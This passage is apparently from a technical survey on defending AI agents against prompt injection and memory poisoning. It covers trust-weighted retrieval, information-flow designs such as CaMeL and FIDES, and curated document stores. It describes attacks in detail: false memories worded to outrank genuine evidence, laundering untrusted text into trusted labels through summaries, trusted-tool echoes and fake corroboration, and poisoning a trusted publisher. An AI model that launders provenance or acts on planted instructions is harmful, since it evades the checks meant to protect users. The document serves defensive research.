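score = w_s · sim + w_t · τ + other terms

Here sim is the memory's similarity to the question, τ (tau) is the memory's trust level, and w_s and w_t are weights. The other terms include age and past usefulness. Untrusted text has a τ of 0, and the user's own conversations have a τ of 0.7. In the experiment, the false memories had a τ of 0 and the genuine ones had a τ of 0.7.

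Suppose a genuine memory has similarity s_g and a false one has similarity s_f, and the other terms are equal. The genuine memory ranks higher if

w_s · s_g + 0.7 · w_t > w_s · s_f

Subtracting w_s · s_g from both sides and dividing by w_s gives

s_f − s_g < 0.7 · w_t / w_s

The right-hand side is the margin, the largest advantage in similarity that trust can overcome. As shipped, Aegis had a trust weight of 0.15 and a similarity weight of 0.60, so the margin was 0.105/0.60, or 0.175. The false memories were worded to resemble the question, which made them 0.32 more similar to it than the genuine evidence was, so they outranked the evidence despite their low trust level.

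Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45. This increased the margin to 0.245/0.45, or 0.544, well above 0.32.

| Setting | Margin | Accuracy | False memories' share of context | Questions where a false memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust weighting | none | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| As shipped | 0.175 | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Corrected | 0.544 | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

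The shipped setting produced only two more correct answers out of 120 than no trust weighting, which could easily be chance. The corrected setting raised accuracy, but it stayed far below the original 0.850.

### When the answer comes from an untrusted source

In the main experiment, the untrusted memories were exactly the false ones. Real labels are never this informative, so Karunanidhi built two more collections.

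One dataset contained the same false memories, but about a fifth of each question's harmless exchanges were also labelled untrusted. As a result, roughly 94% of the text labelled untrusted was harmless. The corrected weights still raised accuracy from 0.3167 to 0.7000. However, none of the relabelled exchanges contained an answer, so ranking them lower also removed distractions. Karunanidhi therefore treats 0.7000 as an upper limit on the benefit.

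The other collection contained no false memories, but the exchanges with the correct answers carried the untrusted label. Without trust weighting, accuracy was 0.8583. With the corrected weights, it fell to 0.0417 because no memory containing an answer reached the model for any of the 120 questions. The model usually abstained and seldom made up an answer.

The 0.544 margin explains this collapse. Similarity can't exceed 1, so an untrusted memory can never outrank a trusted one whose similarity is above 0.456 (1 minus 0.544). If 15 trusted memories on roughly the same subject exceed that level, they fill every place in the context. Lowering the trust weight would let harmless untrusted text back in, but it would also help false text written to match the question. False text may also be more likely than harmless text to stay in the context under a strict setting. At the corrected weights,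 false memories still made up 8.8% of the context in the main experiment, while harmless untrusted exchanges disappeared entirely from the context in the collection that included them.

A collection where every answer comes from an untrusted source is an extreme case. Karunanidhi estimates that if untrusted sources supplied 10% of the evidence, an agent would fail to answer about 10% of the questions it otherwise could. An attacker could also cause such failures by routing genuine information through an untrusted channel.

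These numbers are specific to one memory system, one embedding model and one answering model, and they depend on correct labels. An attacker who gets false text relabelled as trusted, for example through laundering, would avoid the trust penalty. The derivation applies to any ranking that adds trust to similarity, but the margin an operator needs will vary with the collection.

In a reviewed store where every document has the same trust tier, the trust term adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A document that states a false limit but passes review as official documentation gets the same bonus as an accurate one. The trust weight matters when an operator mixes tiers or searches the store and the web together. If only a forum answer explains why uploads fail on one operating system, a large trust weight could rank it below 15 pages of the official manual that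 don't mention the problem.

### Limits on space or time instead of a penalty

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the trust weight with a limit on how much of the retrieved context untrusted text may fill. For example, the software might reserve 12 of 15 places for trusted passages and leave three for untrusted ones. False untrusted text could then fill at most three places, however closely it matched the question, and accurate untrusted text could still reach the model.

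Nobody has yet tested a cap on untrusted passages in Aegis, and the limit would be hard to choose. The false memories in the main experiment filled only three of 15 places, so a cap of three would have admitted them all. A cap of one would admit less false text, but an accurate untrusted passage would then have to outrank every false one to be included. The cap might work better with visible labels, which could show the model that the passage that differed from the others came from a forum.

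Xu and colleagues instead limit how long unchecked documents stay visible. Their store lets new documents compete equally in the ranking for a short period, then hides any that haven't passed checks of both source and content. When checking fell behind, the median number of poisoned results was 7 with this limit, compared with 34 when new documents stayed visible until the checks finished. Hiding every document until it had passed would have avoided this exposure entirely, but it delayed harmless documents by up to 6.3 seconds in their tests. A much longer delay is usually acceptable for a store of software manuals, so its operator has little reason to let agents read documents before review.

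## Provenance labels as limits on what retrieved text may cause

A model can ignore a label printed above a passage, and a ranking that favours trusted sources still lets some untrusted text through. The agent's software can also use labels when the model proposes an action. The software works out which text could have influenced the proposal and refuses the action if any of that text came from a source with too low a trust tier. The model takes no part in this check, so the attacker's wording doesn't affect the result, however persuasive it is.

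### Integrity levels

An integrity level is a trust tier that software uses to decide what a piece of text may cause. The general technique is called information-flow control, and it dates from the 1970s. In its simplest form there are two levels, 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, and anything made from several inputs takes the lowest level among them:

level(result) = min(level(input 1), …, level(input n))

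Nobody can reliably tell which sentences in the context the model used, so the whole context counts as an input to everything it writes. A single untrusted page therefore lowers the trust level of every later proposal.

Suppose a programmer asks the coding agent to add file uploads and install whatever packages that requires. The operator's policy lets the agent read at any level, but installing a package requires level 1 because installation runs other people's code on the programmer's machine.

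| Step | Level of the new text | Level of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer makes the request | 1 | 1 |
| The agent reads the reviewed manual, which names a package for uploads | 1 | 1 |
| The agent fetches a live web page about an error message | 0 | 0 |
| The agent proposes to install a package | 0, inherited from the context | The software refuses |

The software would have allowed the installation if the agent had proposed it before fetching the web page. After the fetch, the software refuses any package the agent names. That stops an attack if the web page persuaded the agent to install something malicious. But if the agent wanted the package from the manual, the refusal blocks useful work, and the programmer has to approve the installation by hand. Two 2025 designs, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce these unnecessary refusals by keeping untrusted text away from the model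 that chooses the actions.

### CaMeL

CaMeL builds on a pattern with two language models that Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how the design works. One model, the planner, turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts values from the retrieved text but has no access to tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

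The interpreter tags every value. In the formal version presented in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), each tag lists the sources that influenced the value and the components that may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the operator's policy.

For the upload task, the plan might be to open the manual, extract the package name and install that package. If the name came from a web page instead, an attacker could substitute another package. The name would still carry the web page's tag, so the policy could block the installation. Planted text can change a value the plan uses, but it can't add a step to the plan.

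Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with comparable task performance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) reports a drop of up to 30% in completed tasks for designs of this kind. CaMeL was also considerably slower than simple filters in tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026).

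*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) later tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with several models, and all of them resisted all 105 attacks, even with the policy checks turned off. So on these tasks, separating the plan from the data was enough to stop the attacks.

The main drawback for an agent that reads documentation is that its plan can't depend on what it finds. For example, the steps an upload function needs are often unclear until someone reads the manual, but the planner has to write the plan first. The planner also needs the format of each tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add these formats to the tool descriptions in two benchmarks before the agents performed reasonably well.

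### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a design from Microsoft. Its planner chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns text with a lower level than the context, the software stores that text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool unread, or ask a second model, which has no tools, a question about it. To read the full text, the planner can open the variable, but the context then drops to the text's level.

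The planner can also restrict the second model's answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. That answer carries only one bit, too little for an instruction, so a policy may let it influence an important action. In the upload example, the planner could ask whether the error on the web page affects version 4.2 of the library. An attacker could make the answer wrong, but couldn't use it to name a package.

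FIDES also tracks confidentiality by recording who may read each piece of data. Text derived from two documents may go only to people allowed to read both. This can prevent a leak even after planted text has influenced the planner. But the tracking covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the data from the sequence of calls.

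Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o, leaving out the fixed-format answers because few tasks needed them. Of the attacks, 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with them on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers rejected these after inspecting them.

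The next table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text recovered part of the lost work in three of the four settings. In the travel setting it made things worse, mainly because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. Using OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised the travel figure from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably lose less work.

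Some of the losses come from the design of the defence rather than the model's ability. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file lowers the context's level, so the software blocks the payment. A coding agent that has to follow an installation guide from the web would have the same problem.

### Later designs

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES. They argue that earlier comparisons unfairly matched agents working without human help against ordinary agents that would, in practice, need approval for every important action. They therefore counted approvals as well as completed tasks.

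Prudentia shows the planner which levels and policies apply, so the planner can avoid opening a variable needlessly. It also lets the planner ask the user to endorse a document, which raises the document to trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask before each important action. With o4-mini, it cut the approvals needed across the benchmark from 36.8 to 19.2 but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

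Other researchers have tried to make the lowest-level rule less restrictive. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns of label creep, in which cautious labelling spreads until the agent can do hardly anything. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected each tool call and drops the labels of the rest. In the upload example, it might determine that the package name came from the manual and allow the installation. It removed more of the unnecessary labels than any earlier method it was compared with, the best of which removed 38.3%. It kept the labels for almost all of the attacks but missed some, so an operator who adopts it gives up some certainty.

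Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVISO*, also rely on learned judgement. They start from the principle that outside text may supply details but may not change the goal or the target. For example, an invoice may supply the amount of a payment, but the recipient must come from the user. They train a controller to choose between the agent's proposed action and an alternative, such as a refusal. Because the controller learns from the outcomes of past decisions rather than applying the principle as a fixed rule, it can't guarantee that it will block every forbidden payment.

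### What a curated store adds

Admitting a document to a store is like endorsing it in advance. A reviewer approves the manual once, and every agent that reads it afterwards can keep its context at level 1 and so follow the installation steps without asking the programmer about each one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) identifies the need for this, noting that agents may have good reason to follow external documentation and that strict flow rules can prevent them from doing so.

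The benefit of a trusted label depends on the design. In FIDES, the planner could read a trusted manual and adapt its next steps to it. CaMeL's planner works only from the request, so labelling the manual as trusted would let more values extracted from it pass the policy, but wouldn't let the planner adapt the plan to the text. An operator could avoid this limit by looking up the manual first and including it with the request.

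Nobody appears to have measured how much an agent gains from reading reviewed documents instead of live pages. The evaluations of CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia don't make that comparison. The FIDES results suggest only a rough upper limit on the gain. The FIDES evaluation labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. If every field had been trusted, FIDES would have hidden nothing and would have behaved much like the ordinary agent, which completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, compared with 52.5% for FIDES. A curated store could not recover all of that difference, because the files in those tasks concern one user's payments and personal details, which wouldn't be in any manual the store held.

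A proper test would run coding tasks that depend on documentation under two conditions, once with the documents labelled untrusted and once with them labelled trusted, and count how many actions the software blocked each time. It would also need to include attacks on the admission process, since a poisoned document is more dangerous when it is labelled trusted.

The benefit also shrinks quickly if the agent sometimes goes back to the web. If a task needs ten lookups and the store has an independent 90% chance of answering each one, the chance that the agent never needs a live page is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In the other 65% of tasks, the plain lowest-level rule would drop the context to level 0. Hiding live pages in variables, as FIDES does, reduces this problem.

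### Three ways to launder an origin

All these designs need the label to stay with the text. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways an attacker can separate them.

The agent may do this unprompted when it summarises, for example by saving a web page's recommendation of a malicious package to its memory in its own words.

A trusted tool can also return the text. If the agent pastes the recommendation into the company's issue tracker, which is trusted, and later retrieves it in a search, software that labels text by the last tool to return it would mark the recommendation as trusted.

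An attacker can also fake corroboration by publishing the recommendation on several sites. Software that raises a claim's level when several sources agree would then promote it, even though the attacker owns all of them.

Agents that write notes into a curated store expose it to all three. Even a store that only people can edit is at risk if its reviewers accept agreement between websites as evidence.

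### Louck's theorem

Louck compares ways of deciding whether a remembered item may cause an important action, such as a payment or a change of settings. Some defences judge the item by its content. Others judge it by its lineage, a record of which earlier items it came from. Let D(x) be the level a defence gives item x, and let t be any of the three laundering methods. The defence is malleable if, for some x and t,

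D(t(x)) > D(x)

This means that an attacker can raise an item's level without any trusted source or user having agreed to it.

Louck then proves three results about a small formal model of an agent's memory. If the decision depends on content, or on lineage the software infers from content, the defence is malleable and an attack can succeed. The shortest attack is to store untrusted text, paraphrase it and act on it. An attack can also succeed if the software doesn't fix an item's origin when it writes the item. No attack succeeds if the software does fix the origin then and raises the item's level only when at least two independent trusted sources agree or the user authorises the specific action.

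A program checked these results by examining every state the model can reach, 3,270 states for the last result. The model has only three memory slots and at most two sessions. Louck argues that the last result holds for memories of any size. Software verified one step of that argument, and the rest is proved by hand.

The result on content and lineage follows fairly directly from the definitions, because if an attacker can rewrite everything a check examines, a good enough rewrite will pass. It still gives anyone running a store a practical reason to record a text's origin on arrival, since inspecting the text later cannot reliably recover it.

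Louck's own defence applies that lesson. A monitor outside the model labels each item by the channel it came through. Anything the agent derives from untrusted text stays untrusted, even if the new wording is harmless. When the agent passes untrusted text to a trusted tool, the tool's output becomes untrusted. The defence depends on the monitor identifying each channel correctly. If an attacker takes over a trusted channel, the monitor will label the attacker's text as trusted.

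### How the defence performed

Louck tested five kinds of defence on eight models from six companies. The attacks were attempts to trigger an important action using either untrusted text in its original form or laundered text.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking lineage | 0% | 47% |
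| Information-flow rule that assumes memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| Louck's defence | 0% | 0% |

Louck's defence stopped all 192 attempts through each route, which is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2%. It also allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources supported. Legitimate actions that rested on an untrusted source alone needed the user's confirmation.

The information-flow row represents CaMeL and FIDES, but Louck ran neither system. The row shows what happens when software treats everything in memory as trusted, which neither design requires. The lineage row likewise represents systems such as the one in *MemLineage* (2026), which attaches a signed trust label to each memory entry and keeps it across sessions. The signature stops an attacker from editing the label, but the software still has to detect that a new note came from an old page. Louck's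 version accepted a note when it found no clear ancestor.

Louck also tried a stricter version that rejected such notes. The success rate of laundering by summary fell from 78% to 0%, but echoes through trusted tools still succeeded 74% of the time. The software also began blocking every legitimate action whose lineage was unclear.

### When software rewrites memory

Many agents condense old observations into short memories to save space. This can make text from an untrusted source look trusted, with no further effort by the attacker. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, July 2026) gives the example of a web page containing an instruction to resume a workflow. The model that condenses the memory records the instruction as "user workflow memory", and in a later session the agent treats it as something the user wanted.

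In one set of tests, based on AgentDojo and a small Qwen model, 99.0% of the malicious memories ended up looking like user history or confirmation, but only 8.3% immediately led to a harmful action. An agent's memory can therefore contain a lot of mislabelled text even when few attacks succeed immediately.

One defence is a firewall between the agent's memory and its tools. It stores each memory's source in a separate field that the model can't edit, and a claim gets no more authority than the least trusted source behind it. Before a tool call, the firewall finds the memories that supplied the call's details and compares their authority with the risk of the action.

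When the labels were correct, the firewall blocked every unauthorised high-risk action in the tests. Writing the source into the memory's text, with no firewall, didn't help. In one test with 30 attacks, the attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time with ordinary memories and 96.7% with memories that mentioned their source. This agrees with the evidence that models don't reliably act on labels written into text.

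When the researchers forged 10% of the user confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Missing labels were safer than false ones, because the software treated an unlabelled memory as having unknown origin. With a fifth of the labels missing, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81.4% of the legitimate actions.

A curated store would add little under the firewall's policy. Text from a trusted tool ranks above text from the web, but neither can authorise anything beyond reading. Purchases and changes to outside systems or passwords need the user's confirmation. An operator who wants a reviewed manual to authorise an installation would have to write a more permissive policy.

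Laundering can also happen within one long session, when the software summarises earlier messages to make room. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in Claude Code and Codex, all of which the software inserted as messages from the user. This matters for tools such as Progent, which uses the user's request to work out what an agent may do.

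The researchers adapted Progent to set new permissions for each request. In one test, the user named the account for a rent payment, and an attacker's notice listed a different account but contained no instruction. Permissions based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, while permissions based on the user's own words never did. Their solution authenticates each user message on arrival and sets permissions only from the exact text of those messages, though the agent can still read the summary. With this solution in place, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked AgentDojo tasks.

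Fei and colleagues also prove a limit on any check that sees only text. Let p_L be the chance that it accepts a value from a legitimate document and p_A the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well the best possible test could tell the two kinds of document apart. It runs from 0, when they are indistinguishable, to 1. If an attacker writes a fake manual page exactly like a real one, TV is 0, and the check accepts both equally often. A better model wouldn't change this. The operator has to establish where the page came from, and admission to a store is an opportunity to do so.

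### What a correct label still lets through

Integrity levels limit an agent's actions but have much less effect on the information it relies on. Costa and colleagues point out that a malicious email could make the second model return an empty summary without breaking any rule. In Louck's tests, false memories still biased the agent's answers under every defence, because he chose to restrict only important actions.

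If the operator of a coding agent counts editing a file as an important action, the agent can't write code without approval once it has read a live page. If the operator doesn't count it, the false 50-megabyte upload limit can go straight into the program. Hiding the page in a variable wouldn't keep the false limit out, because the second model would extract the number 50 and the planner would pass it on.

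A compromised publisher is harder to deal with, because every label is accurate. If an attacker uses the maintainers' account to add a malicious package to the official manual and the reviewer misses it, the context stays at level 1 and the software allows the installation. Kolluri and colleagues state that Prudentia is not meant to stop attacks through trusted sources.

Louck's requirement for two trusted sources wouldn't catch this attack either. His algorithm requires corroboration only when a value comes from an untrusted item, and accepts a value from a trusted source without it. An operator could require a second source for every installation, but the sources would have to be independent. The obvious second source is the package's entry in a public registry, which the maintainers' account may also control. The software could ask the programmer to confirm each installation, but a programmer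 who sees that the official manual recommends the package will probably agree.

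## Coverage, and what to do when the store has no answer

An operator can review and label only the documents in the store. Coverage is the share of an agent's questions whose answers are in the store. If the coding agent asks 200 questions in a month and the store has answers to 170, coverage is 85%. The agent needs another way to handle the remaining 30, and an unrestricted web search would expose it to the same planted text as before.

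### Three ways to miss an answer

Suppose the agent looks up the upload limit and gets no answer or the wrong one. The store may not have the page. It may have the page, but the search may have ranked it too low for the agent to see. Or the page may have reached the context and the agent misread it. Only the missing page is a coverage failure, and adding documents won't fix poor search ranking or a misreading.

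If c is coverage, r is the chance that the search finds a document the store holds, and u is the chance that the agent then uses it correctly, then

P(correct answer from the store) = c × r × u

In an invented example where c is 0.85 and both r and u are 0.9, the agent gets correct answers from the store for about 69% of its questions.

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, separated poor searching from poor use of the results. They ran six agents on the 830 difficult questions from *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark's fixed document collection contains the evidence for every question, so no failure could be due to a missing document. The agents answered 38.0% to 74.1% of the questions correctly. For five of the six, 52% to 64% of failures were runs in which the search never returned a document with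 the answer. In their other failures, these agents retrieved at least one such document but gave a wrong answer or none.

All six agents used the same search software, but the lowest-scoring agent found on average 52.0% of the documents containing the answer and the highest-scoring found 78.7%. Liu and Zhu attribute the difference to how the agents worded their queries. Changing the search software can also improve results. When Chen and colleagues replaced keyword ranking with embedding ranking, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1% with no change to the documents.

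An agent that finds nothing can't easily tell whether the document is missing or the search failed, so it tends to keep looking. In Liu and Zhu's tests, failed runs lasted 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. The extra searching rarely helped, because agents usually found the evidence early or never found it. Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers. An operator can therefore limit how long an agent searches the store before using a fallback. For simple documentation lookups, a much lower limit would probably be enough.

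### How coverage depends on the task

Coverage is likely to be high when all the questions concern one software library. The library has a finite number of functions, its maintainers wrote the manual to explain them, and the operator can copy the whole manual into the store. Most gaps will be questions the maintainers didn't anticipate, such as why uploads fail on one operating system. There seems to be no published coverage figure for a store of software manuals.

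Open research is much harder to cover. BrowseComp, the source of BrowseComp-Plus's questions, has 1,266 questions about obscure facts. *CORE* (2026) describes a set of 232 BrowseComp questions (18% of the total) with evidence in Wikipedia. It used a copy of Wikipedia containing 6.1 million articles.

A larger collection doesn't necessarily do better. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) searched ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million web documents that NVIDIA assembled to train language models, for support for the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. In the first version, only 57 questions (7%) passed. A later version has 80 questions, but they had revised 43 of them.

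These figures are hard to compare because the two projects applied different standards. The Wikipedia set requires pages that support the answer. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also required support for every clue in the question and evidence against every plausible rival answer, and their keyword search may have missed documents in the store. The 7% is therefore a strict minimum rather than an estimate of coverage. An operator must also choose a standard. One page can answer a question about one library's upload limit, but a question about which of 40 libraries accept files over 50 megabytes may need 40 pages.

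Filling gaps is slow even for people who already know the questions and answers. Chen and colleagues started with all 1,266 BrowseComp questions and gathered complete evidence for 830 (66%). They dropped the others because a model couldn't find supporting pages, pages wouldn't download, or human checkers couldn't confirm the evidence. The checking took 14 students more than 400 hours, or about half an hour for each question kept.

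Operators can estimate coverage for their own agents by taking a random sample of past lookups and having someone search the store thoroughly for each answer. If the store has answers to 170 of 200 lookups, coverage is probably between 80% and 90%. The same person can note whether the agent's own search found the document and whether the agent used it correctly, which gives estimates of r and u. The sample should come from the agent's current work, because a store that covers questions about one library may have nothing on the next one the team adopts.

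### Fixed collections compared with live search

A fair comparison would test the same agent on the same questions, once with live search and once with a fixed collection assembled by someone who hadn't seen the questions. Each published experiment meets only some of these conditions.

Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built CompactDS, a collection of 639 million documents that includes filtered web pages, Wikipedia, books, academic papers, code and forum posts. They didn't choose documents to match the test questions, and they removed paragraphs that closely resembled those questions. They compared CompactDS with Google Search on five sets of exam-style questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, averaged 48.3% with no documents, 51.3% with Google and 55.1% with CompactDS.

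Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers removed test questions from the sources. They deleted a paragraph from Google's results if it shared any run of 13 words with the question, but deleted one from CompactDS only if the overlap was much larger. On MMLU Pro, one of the exam sets, Google scored 46.4% before the deletions and 42.8% after them, both below CompactDS's 53.1%. The researchers also had trouble downloading many of the pages Google found. With QwQ 32B, a stronger model, the two sources performed about equally.

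These were single lookups for exam questions, not agents working on a task. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) tested research agents that search repeatedly and write reports. It took 1,000 questions from Bing's search logs and measured how many key points from the pages that users had clicked appeared in each report. It ran five of the agents with both their usual commercial search and a fixed collection of about 87 million popular English web pages, and four did better with the fixed collection. But the clicked pages came from the same web collection, which the researchers chose partly because it matched the questions, so the result is weak evidence about coverage.

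Liu and Zhu also ran four of their agents on the live web with 200 BrowseComp questions. All four scored lower than they had on BrowseComp-Plus, where the collection was certain to contain the evidence.

| Model or agent and test | Fixed collection | Live search | Was the collection matched to the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of five exam sets | 55.1% | 51.3% | No |
| QwQ 32B, graduate-level science | 63.1% | 63.1% | No |
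| QwQ 32B, competition mathematics | 93.2% | 94.0% | No |
| GPT-Researcher, key points in reports | 64.7% | 60.6% | Yes, through users' clicks |
| OpenDeepSearch, key points in reports | 42.8% | 32.9% | Yes, through users' clicks |
| GLM 5.1, BrowseComp questions (different samples) | 74.1% | 64.0% | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, BrowseComp questions (different samples) | 55.2% | 30.5% | Yes |

Most later collections also include the answers by design, because their makers want to train or test agents rather than measure coverage. *OpenResearcher* (2026) searched for each question together with its answer and added the pages it found to 15 million web documents. *HybridResearcher* (2026) uses 21 million documents, some of them invented to contain the answers. *SAGE* (2026) starts each collection of about 50,000 academic papers with the papers its questions are about.

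ClimbMix is an exception, but Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues kept only questions answerable from its documents, so their results show how well agents use a collection with full coverage. With search, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85.0% of the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly and at least 90% on each of three other sets. Across the four sets, it missed 34 of 423 questions, but answered 32 of those correctly when given the supporting documents directly in its context. The researchers didn't run the model with live web search.

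Models also answer some questions from memory, which can hide gaps in a collection. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 52.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions with no documents. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) warns that agents on fixed benchmarks often guess the answer from memory and search only to confirm it. An agent that did this would do worse on a library released after its training.

The live web also has gaps. *UniACE* (2026) reports that many BrowseComp questions had become unanswerable because pages had disappeared or changed. A store that copied those pages before that happened would still have the answers.

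A large fixed collection can match live search on some tasks, but the collections that do so are far too large to review. Reviewing CompactDS at two minutes per document would take about 21 million hours. CompactDS is local and fixed, and its makers filtered it for quality, but it includes Reddit posts and web pages by strangers. An operator who uses such a collection gets the protection of a cache, not of a curated store. A team that reviews what it admits will usually have a much smaller store, which will leave more questions unanswered.

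### Fallbacks

If the operator leaves the web tool on and makes no other arrangement, the agent is likely to fill gaps in the store from the web. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) studied how agents research businesses. When a business's own website was hard for agents to use, the share of the finished answer that came from web search rose from 12% to 25%, while the share from the model's training stayed between 7% and 10%. Search use varied a lot by product, and even on easy sites one agent averaged 6.9 searches and another 0.1. The study concerns websites rather than local stores, but an agent may well respond to a gap in a store the same way.

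The table compares four alternatives to unrestricted web search.

| Fallback | Cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | No answer, and perhaps an unfinished task | Nothing from the web, though the agent may guess |
| Ask a person | The person's time, and a delay | Anything the person copies from the web or gets wrong |
| Search a restricted index | Gaps in the index, and reliance on whoever maintains it | Text planted before the index saved the page |
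| Use an isolated reader | Extra model calls, and no direct answers to open-ended questions | Wrong values in the permitted format |

Abstaining works only if the agent recognises that it has no answer. Chen and colleagues asked each model how confident it was and measured the calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The error was 55% to 69% for GPT-4.1, depending on the search method, and 9% to 14% for GPT-5. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better calibrated, but operators shouldn't rely on self-assessment alone.

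Software can enforce abstention by requiring the agent to quote a stored passage for every fact it looks up. A script then checks that the quotation is in the document. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used such a script when they built their benchmark, and point out that a match doesn't show the passage supports the claim. The rule also discards correct answers from memory, but answers from memory are the ones an operator should trust least when a library changes quickly.

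Asking a person takes a lot of their time when coverage is low. If the store fails on 150 of every 1,000 lookups and a person spends five minutes on each failure, they spend 12.5 hours in total. The person may recognise a fake site that would deceive the agent. But if they paste text from a web page into the chat, it arrives as a user message, and the model gives user messages more authority than tool output. Putting the page through the store's normal admission process is safer. That takes longer, but later agents can find the answer without asking again.

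A restricted index is a larger collection of saved pages that the agent searches only when the store has no answer. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) describes a test mode that uses one, built on Wikipedia and a sample of the web. The mode turns off live fetching and lets agents open only saved pages that an earlier search in the same run returned. This rule is meant for controlled experiments, not security, but it also stops an agent from sending out a secret inside a web address. Unlike the indexed search in Codex, the mode doesn't run queries on the live web. A restricted index can still contain planted text, so its pages should have a lower trust tier than reviewed documents.

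### The isolated reader

An isolated reader lets an agent get information from a live page without reading the page itself. The agent writes a question and specifies the form of the answer, such as a whole number of megabytes. Ordinary software fetches a page and gives it to the reader, a separate model with no tools or private data. The software passes the reader's answer to the agent only if it has the required form. FIDES, the Microsoft design that hides untrusted text in variables, includes a similar second model.

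The form of the answer limits how much an attacker can communicate to the agent. If there are n possible answers, each one carries at most

log₂(n) bits

A yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit, a choice from 16 listed versions carries 4, and a whole number from 1 to 1,000 carries about 10. These are all too small to hold an instruction. But 100 characters of free text, using only the 26 letters and a space, can carry about 475 bits, which is enough for one. An isolated reader that returns a free-text summary can therefore pass an injection to the agent.

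Even a short answer, such as an upload limit, can be wrong, so the agent should treat it as untrusted and test it where possible.

Isolation also doesn't stop secrets from leaking through the search query. The main agent writes the query and may have secrets in its context, so an injection through another channel, such as a bug report, could get it to include a password. The operator can reduce this risk by having software fill in a fixed template with the library's name, its version and the function's name, all taken from approved lists.

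Many useful questions don't have short answers. "Why do uploads fail on this operating system?" may need a paragraph of explanation and some code. The reader could show its explanation to the programmer and keep it out of the agent's context. The text might still mislead the programmer, but it couldn't redirect the agent. There is little evidence on how much this design would hinder a coding agent's work, and the FIDES tests didn't include fixed-format answers.

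### Data voids and the web fallback

A serious objection to any fallback that reads the web is that the questions a store can't answer may be the ones on which the web has little reliable text. The agent would then go online for the subjects on which an attacker's pages would have the least competition. Researchers call such a subject a data void.

For example, an agent that found nothing in the store about Zscaler's fake Python library, requests-secure-v2, would search the web for the name, and the attacker's pages would probably dominate the results. This is consistent with Chang and colleagues' experiments, in which planted documents succeeded less often when several genuine documents closely matched the question.

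A test published in March 2025 by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, gives some idea of how often data voids affect chatbots. heise online's *Poisoning training data* reports that NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of cases. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produces no original reporting.

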